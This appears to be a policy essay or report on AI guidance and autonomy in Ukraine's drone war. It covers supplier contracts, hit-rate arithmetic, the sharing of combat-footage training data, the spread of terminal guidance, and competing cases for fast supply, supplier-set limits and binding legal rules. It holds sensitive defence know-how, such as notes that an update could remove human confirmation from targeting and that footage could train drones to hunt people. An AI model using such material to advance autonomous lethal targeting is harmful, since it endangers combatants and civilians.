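Auterion, a firm with offices in the United States and Germany, supplies a guidance kit called Skynode S, a small computer that drone manufacturers mount on their own airframes and connect to the camera and flight controls. After the pilot marks a target, the kit flies the drone for the last stretch. In July 2025 Auterion announced a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million to send Ukraine 33,000 kits by the end of the year, or roughly $1,500 per kit. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian firm, told CSIS that its own guidance module cost $50 to $100, although Auterion's contract price may include support and the two products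 may differ in quality.

The German firm Helsing builds whole drones around its software. Its HF-1 is a fairly simple one-way attack drone made with Ukrainian industry, and Germany paid for an order of 4,000. In February 2025 Helsing announced that it would produce another 6,000 drones for Ukraine, all of its newer HX-2 model. Helsing designed the HX-2 to fly up to 100 kilometres and, without a continuous data link, to search for a target, find it again after losing sight of it, and attack. It also intended one operator to be able to control several at once. The company says that a person stays involved in all critical decisions. The HX-2's results in frontline trials were later disputed.

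| System and maker | Role | Reported quantity | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector, Quantum Systems | Reconnaissance | More than 500 deployed | CSIS |
| Skydio drones | Reconnaissance | About 1,000 shipped | CSIS |
| V-BAT, Shield AI | Long-range reconnaissance | More than 200 ordered | CSIS, from the company |
| Skynode S, Auterion | Guidance kit | 33,000 ordered | Auterion |
| HF-1, Helsing | One-way attack | 4,000 ordered | Helsing |
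| HX-2, Helsing | One-way attack | 6,000 announced | Helsing |

Firms may not be able to deliver drones as soon as they are ordered. When Ukraine ordered its V-BATs, for example, Shield AI could build only 120 a year. The company won that order after a 2024 demonstration in which a V-BAT flew 95 kilometres into contested territory and found a Russian air defence battery, which the Ukrainians then struck with HIMARS rockets.

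### How much terminal guidance improves the odds

A strike succeeds only if several things go right one after another, so the chance of a hit is roughly a product:

hit = launch × arrival × control in the last stretch × aim

Suppose, for illustration, that 90 percent of drones launch properly and 70 percent of those reach the target area. Because of jamming, pilots keep control of only 40 percent of those through the last stretch, and 80 percent of the drones still under control strike the target. About 20 percent of all drones then hit (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.8). If terminal guidance raises the 40 percent to 90 percent, about 45 percent hit, and a unit needs a little over two drones per hit instead of five.

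CSIS reports a much larger improvement, with success rates rising from 10 to 20 percent to 70 to 80 percent. It also says that hitting a target now often takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. According to CSIS, people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on the success rates. However, nobody has published a count of strikes to support them, and the companies have a commercial interest because they sell guidance. CSIS calls the change a three- to fourfold improvement, but its ranges imply anything from three and a half to eight times.

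In the illustration, guidance in the last stretch could not produce CSIS's result alone. Even perfect control would give only 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 × 0.8, or about 50 percent, because it cannot help drones that fail earlier. CSIS's interviewees may have counted only attacks in which the drone had already locked on. In that case only the last two terms apply, and 0.9 × 0.8 is 72 percent, which is within CSIS's range. The "autonomous hit rates" of over 70 percent that DroneXL (2026), a trade site, took from the Times's reporting on Schmidt's attack drones may also count only such attacks.

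Some modules also help before the last stretch. VGI-9, a widely used targeting system, has a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction while it crosses a jammed area. This would raise the second term.

The benefit also depends heavily on the pilot. Front-line operators told CSIS that missions with cheap first-person-view (FPV) drones, flown through a live video feed, usually succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time, while highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50 percent. Guidance should therefore help beginners most, and they can learn to use it in a day or less. But soldiers and technicians who work with AI-enhanced weapons told the Times that they tend to be less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. VGI-9, for instance, can usually hit a tank but not a chosen weak point on it. If software lowers the aim term in the illustration from 0.8 to 0.6, the 45 percent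 falls to 34 percent, still well above 20 percent.

### How combat footage trains the systems

Like the Americans who retrained Maven, Ukraine's Avengers team found in 2022 that its models needed new training images when the fighting changed. Its first models used footage from fixed cameras along main roads. They became much less useful once Russian forces retreated from the north and stopped driving freely past the cameras. Drone footage showed the same vehicles from different angles and at different sizes, so the team had to collect new images.

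Volunteers and private companies helped to label the training data under common rules covering details such as resolution and season. According to CSIS, the team also keeps a separate set of images for testing, with tanks in different colours, in bushes or under nets. It doesn't train any models on these images, so a model cannot score well just by memorising its training examples. The team found that several small models, each for a particular kind of footage, did better than one large one. Small models also suit the cheap chips that fit in a drone.

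Avengers Labs, which has roughly five million labelled frames, is built on this collection. CSIS and the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describe how companies get access. A company applies, and the ministry checks it for sanctions and for owners or managers with ties to Russia. Once it has a licence agreement, the company can ask for footage that resembles what its own drone would see, for instance from a certain altitude and type of camera. It trains its model inside the ministry's protected environment and never receives the raw video. This protects the records of Ukrainian positions and tactics, but the company still takes away the trained model and whatever it has learned from the footage.

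Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, said that by 12 May 2026 more than 100 companies were training over 80 models on Brave1 Dataroom, the platform for aerial targets that Ukraine built with Palantir. He had said in March that access to battlefield data would also let Schmidt's company improve its systems faster.

Foreign governments now want the data as well. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*, a press release of 24 August 2026, announced that Britain would be the first international partner with access to Avengers Labs. Ukraine, itself a supplier in this exchange, gets help from British universities, researchers and technology companies in return. The first pilot project to near use will protect a British defence site, using AI to detect intruders through buried fibre-optic cables. Three days after the announcement, a defence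 source told Janes (2026) that Britain was also considering using the data for decision support and target identification.

The ministry says that a detection system trained on the Avengers data finds 70 percent of all enemy targets in real time and processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. The 70 percent is hard to judge because the ministry gives no false alarm rate, and a program could find nearly all the targets by flagging almost every object in the video. The figure is also for software that helps people watch video in Delta, and a small model on a drone's own chip may do worse.

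### How much autonomy is in daily use

Drones with some autonomy were rare in 2024. Ukraine built about two million drones that year and began buying 10,000 that had some autonomy. Their use then spread quickly, and by the end of 2025 NORDA Dynamics alone had provided front-line units with more than 50,000 guidance modules. In December 2025, however, the Times reported that drones under full human control were still far more abundant and caused most battlefield wounds.

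A defence source said on 2 September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). This is the best recent figure, but the source is anonymous, and both Ukraine and the manufacturer would benefit from a high number. That is about 110 Hornets a day. The Ukrainian ministry says Delta records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit every day, so even if every Hornet hit a target, they would account for less than 2 percent of the total.

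Other reporting from the autumn describes terminal guidance as routine, with a person still in charge of the target. In late October, NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reported that dozens of Ukrainian units were using a drone from The Fourth Law whose onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres. Its makers told NPR that humans select the target. In September, УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) likewise concluded that AI helps drones and missiles navigate and recognise targets under jamming but cannot yet fully replace the operator.

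There is much less evidence for drones that choose their own targets. In June 2026 the drone maker Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi told New Scientist about a trial in which fully autonomous drones may have killed soldiers for the first time. The Ukrainian site Glavnoe dates the trial to about two years earlier. Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026) quotes him as saying "It's a test" and reports that he said they had never put it into wide use.

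The Ukrainian defence ministry now lists the most common uses for models trained on its data. In one of them, a machine enters an assigned area, detects a target autonomously and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". That wording leaves open whether a person has to confirm the attack. In a drone that already finds, ranks and follows its targets, confirmation is one step in a program, and the manufacturer could probably remove that step with an update.

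## The case for supplying fast and with few conditions

Mykhailo Fedorov, whom President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed as Ukraine's defence minister in July 2026, wants Ukraine to get ahead in autonomous weapons before it regulates them, according to Prensa Libre's *Exministro de Defensa de Ucrania afirma que los robots con IA son* (2026). He is the most outspoken advocate of the broader view that outsiders should give an invaded country their best technology as soon as it is usable, improve it while it is in service, and let that country make most of the decisions about its use.

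Alex Karp of Palantir and Eric Schmidt of Perennial Autonomy share much of this view, though neither would hand everything to machines. In a May 2026 interview with UNITED24 Media, a government-backed Ukrainian outlet, Karp said that people must be able "up to the last moment to pull the plug" (*Palantir’s AI Vision Meets Its Strongest Test in Ukraine*). Schmidt told Gardels, in *AI & Drones*, that people must keep control of nuclear weapons. All three men talk more about the future of war than about the terms of supply, so their case for few conditions is mostly implicit in their reasons for speed.

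### Self-defence and the cost of delay

Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises a right of individual and collective self-defence, so Ukraine may fight the invasion and other states may help it. Karp makes a looser, more practical argument that the world order is obviously not strong enough to protect a country that lacks the means to defend itself. Such a country needs others to supply it with weapons.

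Karp's argument is a good reason to arm Ukraine, but it is irrelevant to whether a given weapon works. A country with every right to fight can still receive a drone that attacks the wrong truck. The laws on how to fight also bind the defender as much as the invader. A supplier could therefore accept the argument in full and still test every update before releasing it.

Urgency is a better argument for cutting tests. In the Milken Institute's *The Future of Warfare* (2025), Schmidt said that Russian forces adopt a Ukrainian innovation within six weeks. He also said that the successful drone companies reprogram their software daily, while the Pentagon takes about ten years to release something new. By the time a long review ends, the product may no longer be useful.

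Suppose that a guidance update works against Russian jamming for eight weeks, and that 60 percent of untested drones perform properly. Without testing, the army gets the equivalent of 4.8 weeks of faultless use (8 × 0.6). If two weeks of tests raise the share to 90 percent, it gets 5.4 weeks (6 × 0.9). Six weeks of tests would leave only two weeks of use, even if every drone then worked. On these invented numbers, a short test is better than a long one or none. If 80 percent of untested drones worked, skipping the test would be better. But the calculation counts only lost strikes, not people killed by mistake by faulty drones.

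A stronger version of the urgency argument is that Western caution has already caused Ukraine to lose territory. The Americans did withhold a good deal, including precise coordinates inside Russia until the spring of 2024. Kostiuk and colleagues add that limited access to Western long-range weapons constrained Ukraine's strikes deep behind the front, and that Ukraine responded by building a campaign around cheap drones. Fewer deep strikes may have led to lost territory, but showing this would require connecting a particular refusal to a particular retreat and allowing for Ukraine's shortages of soldiers and shells at the time.

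When suppliers set few conditions, a partner's own rules can still limit how it uses AI. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by UNITED24 Media in August 2026, reports that the Ukrainian defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the last stages of an interception. Supporters of fast supply can reasonably argue that a government whose citizens are dying is better placed than a foreign firm to decide which risks to take. However, the ministry can drop these rules, and the same article reports that Ukraine has no official policy on autonomous weapons.

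### The opponent will field autonomy anyway

Schmidt uses the term "asymmetry of restraint" for the pressure that a less scrupulous enemy puts on a careful army. If one side's drones need a person's approval for every shot and the other side's do not, he told Gardels, the more cautious side risks defeat and the deaths of its soldiers. He doubts that democracies could hold out for long. He compares this to the First World War, when one side used poison gas, which states had agreed not to use, and the pressure on the other to match it became irresistible.

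Ukrainian officials describe a similar race. Kyrylo Budanov, the head of the president's office, said in April 2026 that both armies had reached the limits of existing ways of controlling drones, according to Glavnoe's *Budanov announces transition to a new phase of war* (2026). Two months later Fedorov predicted that the Russians would eventually learn to counter Ukraine's medium-range strikes, and that Ukraine would then need cheap drones that search for targets themselves, as dev.ua's *Fedorov* reports. AI-based targeting can cost as little as $25 a drone, according to a Ukrainian volunteer leader cited by War Room (2025), a US Army War College site. At close to that price, Western restraint is unlikely to keep Russia from acquiring it.

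If that is right, a supplier cannot prevent an autonomous arms race by refusing to help Ukraine. Ukraine would also need better defences against Russian autonomy, such as interceptors. But it should copy a Russian drone that attacks without confirmation only if removing the person makes the drone better, and Schmidt himself has given a reason to doubt that it does. He told the Milken Institute in May 2025 that he used to advise people simply to build drones that find and hit a target using AI. He had since learned that this was not good enough, because targets move, the targeting is imperfect and people want to see what they are doing. Drone software has improved since then, and his answer may be different for a drone that has lost its link, because he now expects every serious military to let such a drone finish its attack rather than waste it.

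Schmidt presents all this as a warning. "I'm not in any way endorsing this," he said of algorithmic warfare at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, according to The Sociable. In the case of poison gas, his own parallel, states signed the Geneva Protocol against its use in 1925, seven years after the First World War, and the armies that fought in Europe in the Second World War largely kept gas off the battlefield. The history of gas is therefore evidence that restraint is hard to maintain during a war once the enemy has abandoned it, but not that rules are futile.

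Fedorov goes further and expects autonomous weapons to keep the peace. He told Kramer in *Enter the killer robots* that they are "the new nuclear weapons" and that countries that possess them "will be protected". Nuclear weapons deter partly because very few states have them and a single one can destroy a city, and neither is true of a $25 targeting program. Schmidt has suggested that two sides with a million drones each might be too frightened of the outcome to fight, but he admitted this might be naive. He also quoted a senior Pentagon official who feared that so much weaponry overhead would weaken deterrence.

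### Machines in place of soldiers

Advocates of autonomy sometimes argue that governments have a moral obligation to use technology that can take soldiers out of danger. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* adds that Ukraine's leaders have reached the same conclusion. Drone operators are in particular danger. According to RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*, Russia formed a unit called Rubicon to find and attack them, and Fedorov responded in July 2025 that an operator should be able to fly a drone at the front from any city in the country.

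Robots already do some of the most dangerous work in Ukraine. AP's *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI* cites Zelensky's statement that land robots supported more than 20,000 missions in three months of 2026, including supply runs, medical evacuations and an attack without any soldiers. Fedorov, who wants robots to do much more, announced an "Army of Robots" in September, and Ukrainian media quoted him as aiming for a humanoid robot to kill an enemy soldier within six months. Farrell (2026), in *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative*, cautions that even after the best-known robot assaults, Ukrainian units did not consider ground taken until soldiers stood on it, and that people still have to recharge, reload and repair the machines in the field.

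Some Ukrainian commanders also think Fedorov's plans are out of touch with conditions at the front. In the spring of 2026 a unit called Skala lost four armoured vehicles in an assault near Pokrovsk, and one of Fedorov's advisers called such tactics a crime. Skala replied that it had gone to back up comrades who needed help, and that the adviser should enlist if he knew a better way. Other officers are grateful for the technology. Kyrylo Veres, who commands the K-2 brigade, told Kramer that with Fedorov "we don't have to explain anything".

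So far, soldiers are safer mainly because they can work at a distance. Farrell writes that Ukraine's ground robots are almost never autonomous, and that a person usually drives them over Starlink. Someone who can drive a robot from a cellar can also confirm its target from there. Saving soldiers' lives is a strong reason to supply robots, radio links and terminal guidance, but it justifies removing the person from the decision only where the link fails. Danylo Tsvok, who runs the defence ministry's AI centre, seems to take a similar view. He told AP that the aim was to be efficient on the battlefield, not to reach "100% autonomy".

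### Technology in return for combat data

Fedorov has always presented foreign supply as a trade. The Insider reports that after he met Karp in May 2026, he called the exchange of combat data for technology "win-win cooperation". A foreign company that trains a model on the Avengers Labs footage has to give Ukraine that model in return. Kramer found that about 20 companies had expressed interest by May.

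The supplier also gets feedback from units at the front. Karp called Ukraine's cycle of trial and adjustment "one of, if not the best, I've ever seen". To benefit from it, a supplier has to let its product be used and changed before it is perfect. The feedback also gives Ukraine something to bargain with when a supplier proposes restrictions.

But the trade gives a supplier a reason to send whatever it will learn most from, which may not be what Ukraine most needs. It also gives allied governments a reason to disagree, because several European countries counted access to Ukrainian know-how among the benefits of their support, according to Semafor's *Ukrainian ex-defense minister launches Palantir-backed military tech firm* (2026), and some of that expertise may now go to American firms instead.

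Fedorov has dismissed worries about training lethal AI on the footage, telling Kramer that "the risks are not as high as you think". His aides said the technology was focused mostly on identifying equipment, not soldiers. Yet the ministry's library includes labelled images of infantry, and some of its videos show people running or hiding as a drone closes in. The aides may have described current practice accurately, but a company could use this data to train a drone to hunt people.

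### Drones in place of artillery

Schmidt thinks the strongest case for large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons is humanitarian. He told Gardels that a $500 drone that flies through a single window is far better than artillery that flattens a city block. In the engagements he has seen in Ukraine, trained operators flying first-person-view drones did minimal harm to bystanders.

His evidence is about skilled people with a live view of the target, so it supports supplying cameras, links and training. It doesn't show that a drone would be as careful after losing contact with its operator. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* notes that AI might reduce civilian casualties by reducing human error, but only as far as its training data and the norms of its users allow.

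Harm to bystanders depends on how many weapons an army uses as well as how accurate they are. If a drone is a quarter as likely as a shell to hurt a bystander, but an army launches four times as many drones as shells, the drones hurt just as many people. Accuracy also doesn't protect civilians from an operator who targets them. The outlet that interviewed Karp reports that Russian drone pilots deliberately hunt civilians in some frontline cities.

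### What the advocates stand to gain

Several people who make this case profit from it. *The Dawn of Automated Warfare* (Schmidt, 2025), which Schmidt co-wrote, discloses that he invests in companies supplying drones to Ukraine. Palantir, which Karp runs, was worth more than $440 billion in September 2026, and about half its revenue came from US government contracts. That month Karp became the first investor in Fedorov's new defence firm (*Ousted Ukrainian defense chief lands Palantir CEO as first investor*, Defense News, 2026). *Out of the Ministry and into the VC hotseat* (Lunden, 2026) describes Fedorov's move as a switch "from buyer to seller".

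The timing counts somewhat in Fedorov's favour. He was already calling for autonomy in 2025, long before he had a company. He says Karp proposed working together after the dismissal, and no public evidence shows that they arranged it while he was in office. Even so, the people who decide what Ukraine buys and the people who sell it now belong to a small circle, and a minister who chooses among suppliers may hope to work with one of them later.

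A commercial interest does not make an argument false, and anyone can assess the self-defence argument without trusting Karp. But outsiders cannot check Schmidt's descriptions of the engagements he has seen or Fedorov's claim that the risks are low. They have to rely on the speaker's honesty and judgement, so any commercial interest matters. It matters most for claims about conditions on supply, because tests, audits and limits on use delay suppliers and reduce their sales.

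Statements these men make against their own interest deserve more weight. Schmidt's admission about target-seeking drones is one example. Karp, who had earlier claimed that Palantir was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine, gave Ukrainians much of the credit in his May interview. Officials such as Budanov, who have no known stake in a supplier, make some of the same arguments, though they want their country to receive more weapons.

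### The factual claims behind the case

The moral premises are hard to reject, so most of the disagreement is about facts. The case for few conditions depends on these:

- Russia will field weapons that attack without confirmation whatever Ukraine's suppliers do, and asking for confirmation loses enough strikes to affect the fighting.
- Engineers correct faults at the front fast enough to make up for the harm those faults do in the meantime.
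- Drones take the place of some soldiers and some artillery, instead of adding to the destruction.
- Russia does not respond to the supply by widening the war.
- The technology stays with Ukraine and its partners, or goes out of date before anyone else can use it.
- Conditions cause much of the delay. If money or factory capacity is the real bottleneck, as capacity was for Shield AI's V-BATs, suppliers would gain little time by dropping them.

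## The case for supply within limits the supplier sets

The Biden administration allowed for the possibility that Russia would extend the war beyond Ukraine if Ukraine received enough outside help. In *What America Will and Will Not Do in Ukraine*, a newspaper essay, Biden (2022) announced more advanced rockets for Ukraine and made several promises to Moscow. The United States would not send troops or attack Russian forces unless Russia attacked it or its allies. It would not try to remove Vladimir Putin, and it was "not encouraging or enabling Ukraine to strike beyond its borders". Biden also warned that any use of nuclear weapons would have severe consequences.

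People who take this view want the partner to do well, but think the supplier should decide how far its help goes. Their aim may be restraint, which means keeping the war from spreading, or bargaining, which means using the help to get the partner to do something, such as sign an agreement or join peace talks.

### Managing escalation

Biden's officials worried that Russia would use a nuclear weapon. In the autumn of 2022, intelligence reports put the chance at 50 percent if Ukraine caused a catastrophic collapse of the Russian lines. The Dartmouth Review's *Jake Sullivan on American Strategy* reports this from a talk by Biden's national security adviser, who said "it was our solemn responsibility to worry about it". The estimate applied only if the lines collapsed, which never happened. If officials gave the collapse a one in five chance, the overall risk was about 10 percent, which is still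 very high for the first use of a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

In *Escalation Management in Ukraine*, Stein (2023) calls the administration's method "learning by doing". The administration took a small step, waited for Russia's reaction, and took another if Russia did nothing outside Ukraine. It started with shoulder-fired missiles and moved on to HIMARS, Patriot air defences and tanks. Waiting was useful because nobody in Washington knew Russia's real limits, and Putin may not have known how he would respond to a defeat. But Russia's restraint after one step is weak evidence that it will tolerate the next. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat whom Stein quotes, warned that with small steps "most likely you will not know that you have crossed the red line".

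Lissner and Warden (2026), two former Biden officials, also defend going slowly in *Ukraine and the New Way of War*. They argue that Russia might have attacked NATO if the United States had helped with long-range strikes into Russia in the first days of the invasion. Because the help grew gradually, each increase looked small. They add that fear of escalation did not drive most decisions about what to send, and that tight budgets and low stocks often mattered more. If so, dropping the limits would have sped up only some deliveries.

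Sullivan goes further, rejecting the idea that managing escalation was the main strategy in a July 2025 interview, Suspilne's *Without Biden, I don't believe you would have seen that level*. He acknowledged, though, that the administration restricted long-range strikes into Russia for a significant period and that Biden wanted to avoid direct conflict. Sullivan, Lissner and Warden are all defending their own record, so it is more telling that Lissner and Warden concede Washington withheld some help for longer than necessary.

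Other analysts wanted tighter limits than Biden's. RAND's *U.S. Escalation in Ukraine Needs a Plan* (2024) doubted that letting Ukraine fire American weapons into Russia would change the course of the war or provoke the retaliation Russia had threatened. It objected that each such decision raised the risk of a broader war without offering a way to end the current one.

### Limits that both sides can see

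Early in the Cold War, the game theorist Thomas Schelling explained how enemies can limit a war without negotiating. According to *The Paradoxes of Escalation in Ukraine* (Carson 2022), he observed that such limits rest on sharp differences, such as a river, a border, a uniform or a type of weapon. In the Korean War, for example, American, Chinese and Soviet leaders all regarded bombing across the Yalu River, between North Korea and China, as a serious escalation. A secret American rule against bombing within 30 kilometres of the river would have left more room for error, but the other side would not have known where the line was.

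Carson identified two clear limits in Ukraine in 2022: Western forces did not attack Russian forces, and the fighting stayed on Ukrainian territory. The first limit has held much better than the second.

Most limits on intelligence and software are harder to see. Russian officers can tell which side of a border a missile landed on, but they usually cannot tell whether an American supplied the coordinates, whether those were accurate to 5 metres or 50, or whether a person confirmed the target. These limits can restrain the partner or keep the supplier within its own legal rules, but they will reassure Moscow only if it learns about them and believes them.

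### Why the partner accepts more risk

Economists call it a principal-agent problem when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose interests differ from its own and whose actions it cannot fully control. Here the supplier is the principal and the partner is the agent. Ukraine decides what to strike, but if a strike led Russia to attack a NATO country, Ukraine's suppliers would suffer much of the harm.

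Suppose a strike on a Russian air base is worth 10 units to the partner and 3 to the supplier. A wider war would do another 2,000 units of harm to the partner, which is already fighting, and 10,000 to the supplier. The strike is worthwhile for the partner as long as the chance that it widens the war is below 0.5 percent (10 ÷ 2,000). For the supplier, the chance has to be below 0.03 percent (3 ÷ 10,000). If the chance is between those figures, the two will disagree about the strike even if they agree on all the facts, and no intelligence agency can estimate such small risks reliably.

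The real gap may be larger because, as Lissner and Warden point out, drawing the West into the war might even have helped Kyiv. They add that Ukraine might have become more cautious than the West if Russia had used a nuclear weapon and threatened to use more.

This reasoning explains why a supplier wants limits, but it does not show that the limits are fair. At a risk of 0.05 percent, the strike in the example would benefit the two countries taken together (a gain of 13 units against an expected loss of 6), yet the supplier would still forbid it.

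A supplier can reduce the problem by watching its partner more closely. According to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2025), American officers at Ukrainian bases compared lists of planned targets with US intelligence. The stated purpose was accuracy, but the lists would also have shown Washington what Ukraine was about to do. Ukraine still surprised Washington, as with the *Moskva*, and later took American equipment into Kursk without its approval. Lissner and Warden write that Ukraine generally kept to the limits on American weapons, but hit infrastructure inside Russia with its own drones, over which Western governments had less control. Tight limits can therefore push a capable partner towards weapons over which the supplier has less control.

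### A ladder of involvement

A supplier's part in a strike can be small or large. The list below runs from the least involvement to the most.

1. General warnings. American information helped Ukraine to warn of approaching drones and missiles, as Meduza's *U.S. pause on intelligence sharing with Ukraine affects info* (2025) describes.
2. Location data. In 2022 US officials said they had told Ukraine where Russia's mobile headquarters were. A White House spokeswoman denied that the purpose was to kill generals, according to Meyer (2022), in *The U.S. really wants Russia to know it’s helping Ukraine with intelligence*.
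3. Nominated targets. Task Force Dragon's "points of interest" are the main example.
4. Targets for the supplier's own munitions. With HIMARS, the Americans provided the rockets as well as much of the targeting.
5. Planning of strikes inside the opponent's territory. The CIA supported the drone attack on the Toropets munitions depot in Russia.
6. Autonomy that selects targets itself. The nearest example is the Hornet, if the unconfirmed report about what it does after losing its link is right.

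Real cases do not always fit on one rung, because the kind of help and the place where it is used can vary separately. In January 2024 American and Ukrainian officers jointly planned Operation Lunar Hail, a campaign against about 100 military targets, all in occupied Crimea, according to the Deccan Herald. That spring the "ops box" let the Americans pass coordinates of targets inside Russia, which was a lesser kind of help than joint planning but in a more sensitive place.

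Autonomy also changes when the supplier can refuse. An intelligence officer can decline to send the next set of coordinates, but a firm whose program selects targets may hear about an attack only afterwards, if at all, so it has to build any limit into the code before delivery.

### Ways of limiting the help

The simplest limit is to withhold intelligence on one type of target, as Washington did with senior Russian leaders. This is fairly easy when a person reads each item before sending it. But a program can apply the limit only to things it recognises, and a picture of a headquarters does not show whether a senior leader is inside.

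Geographic limits have been the most prominent. Sanger, Schmitt and Barnes reported in *The U.S. Is Sending Advanced Weapons to Ukraine. But Conditions Apply* that Biden insisted Ukraine not fire the new rockets into Russia, however great the provocation, and that Ukraine promised not to. By June 2024 he had relaxed this limit, saying Ukraine could use American weapons just across the border but not "200 miles into Russia" or against Moscow (The Washington Times, 2024). A border is the kind of limit Schelling described, but an unmarked line somewhere beyond it is much less clear. A supplier of software can use geofencing to enforce a boundary without relying on the recipient's promise.

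The supplier can lower precision by sending only an approximate location and leaving the partner to find the target. The "slightly imprecise" points of interest may be an example. This limit can be dangerous, because a crew that fires at the approximate location without checking may hit whatever is next to the target.

Delaying deliveries gives the supplier time to see how the enemy reacts. It is hard for outsiders to tell deliberate delay from shortage, and Stein notes that low stocks and the need for training would have slowed many deliveries anyway. Delay matters more for software than for tanks because software goes out of date much faster.

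Finally, a supplier can provide a reduced version of its software, as the Americans reportedly did with Maven. A drone maker could supply a program that prevents the drone from attacking without an operator's confirmation. Such a limit works even if the partner dislikes it, but only until the partner's engineers alter the program or write their own.

### Restraint and bargaining

When the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine in March 2025, its officials described the pause mainly as pressure. CIA director John Ratcliffe said Trump had doubted whether Zelensky was "committed to the peace process", according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Freezes Intelligence Sharing With Ukraine* (2025). Trump's envoy Keith Kellogg spoke of ending American entanglement in a proxy war, but he presented the pause itself as a way to get Kyiv's attention, comparing it to "hitting a mule with a two-by-four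 across the nose" in CBS News' *Envoy Keith Kellogg compares Ukraine intel sharing pause to "hitting a mule"*. He suggested the two countries could move forward once Ukraine signed a minerals agreement.

Restraint and bargaining can look the same to the partner, since the help stops in both cases. They differ in what would restore it. A limit meant to prevent a wider war should depend on what Russia might do, even if Kyiv is fully cooperative. In *De-escalate in Ukraine and avoid needless risks*, Kavanagh (2025) accordingly urged Trump to make some or all of the new limits permanent whether or not Zelensky accepted his terms, because a smaller American role would reduce the risk of direct conflict with Russia. A limit meant as pressure should end when the partner gives in. It also has to hurt the partner to work, whereas a supplier practising restraint should want the limit to do as little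 harm as possible.

By this test, the 2025 pause was mostly bargaining. Meduza reports that it affected information used to warn of incoming strikes, and it is hard to see how warning a city about a missile could provoke Russia into attacking NATO.

There is also a serious case for using aid to bargain. In *Does the Security Assistance the US Provides Really Work?*, Miller (2026) writes that, according to research, conditional military aid is usually the most effective way to influence a partner. The United States often avoids conditions because it fears that the partner will turn to China, Russia or Iran. That fear is much weaker with Ukraine, which can hardly turn to Russia, so the United States has more leverage than usual.

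But pressure works best if the partner knows how to end it, and in March 2025 Trump's terms were still unclear, according to CBS News' *As pause on Ukraine support has "emboldened Russia*. A supplier that uses limits as pressure is also harder to believe when it says it is acting out of caution. *US threatens to cut intel sharing with Ukraine* (Rushton, 2026) describes how American officials reportedly threatened in October 2026 to stop sharing intelligence if Ukraine hit Russian oil refineries. The demand took the same form as a limit on target types meant to prevent escalation, but it came just after Trump had announced a deal to import Russian diesel.

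### Whether public limits help the enemy

Critics object that public limits show Russia where its forces are safe. If Moscow knows how far inside Russia American missiles may land, it can keep its bombers and ammunition just beyond that range. The Washington Examiner's *Biden tempts Russian escalation with harebrained Ukraine caution* argued that by insisting so publicly that it did not want escalation, the West risked convincing Putin that he could gain by escalating. McManus (2022), in *Biden's policy makes Ukraine fight by rules Russia doesn't follow*, pointed to Russia's low-key response when Ukrainian drones hit bases deep inside the country.

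Defenders of the limits reply that a secret promise cannot reassure anyone. Stein thinks it plausible that Russia left NATO's supply convoys alone partly because the United States had said it would not fight unless attacked. Defenders also argue that the limits did little to weaken Ukraine. Joselyn, in *President Biden, No Is Still the Best Answer*, cites the US defence secretary's view that long-range strikes would not change the course of the war, and the Pentagon's report that Russia had already moved its bombers out of range. Suspilne quotes Sullivan as saying that the United States had too few long-range missiles for them to be a "silver bullet".

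That standard is too high, since hardly any weapon wins a war by itself. Lissner and Warden accept that Ukraine could have used earlier deliveries of long-range missiles against airfields and supply hubs to support its operations in 2023 and 2024. Even moving the bombers hurt Russia, as Joselyn acknowledges, because it makes them less effective.

A supplier can meet part of the objection by announcing its outer limits and keeping the details vague. *Averting acute escalation in Russia's war against Ukraine*, an Oxford study, treats ambiguity about specific responses as part of the effort to avoid escalation. The Biden administration partly did this when it said openly that it would not send troops to fight but took many of its most provocative steps in secret. Biden's remark about 200 miles was less careful because it gave Russian planners a specific distance to work with, which a general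 promise to stay out of the fighting does not.

Russia has not attacked NATO. Critics of the limits take this as proof that they were unnecessary, while defenders say the limits may be the reason for it. Stein admits that there is no direct evidence of Russia's intentions, and the critics have none either, so the argument remains unsettled. Lissner and Warden write that Moscow seemed to consider nuclear weapons most seriously when its front line was in danger of breaking, not when Ukraine struck Russian territory. If they are right, the limits at the border guarded against the smaller danger. The larger one came from Ukraine's advances on its own soil, where the Americans shared targeting intelligence most freely.

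## The case for binding legal limits on transfers

The United States set its own limits on helping Ukraine, loosened them several times and let the CIA ask for exemptions. The civilians who would suffer from a mistaken strike had no say in these decisions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), rights groups and many governments therefore want rules that a supplier cannot waive when a war becomes urgent.

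Advocates of binding limits write mostly about what autonomous weapons may do, and much less about who may supply them. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that users of these weapons probably won't know who or what they will hit, or when and where. It calls for a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. The ICRC and the UN want the protocol to prohibit weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and weapons that target people, according to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). A separate working paper, which ICRC (2026) summarises, would also restrict autonomous attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A person would have to choose any target that is lawful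 only because of how it is used, such as a van that soldiers have borrowed.

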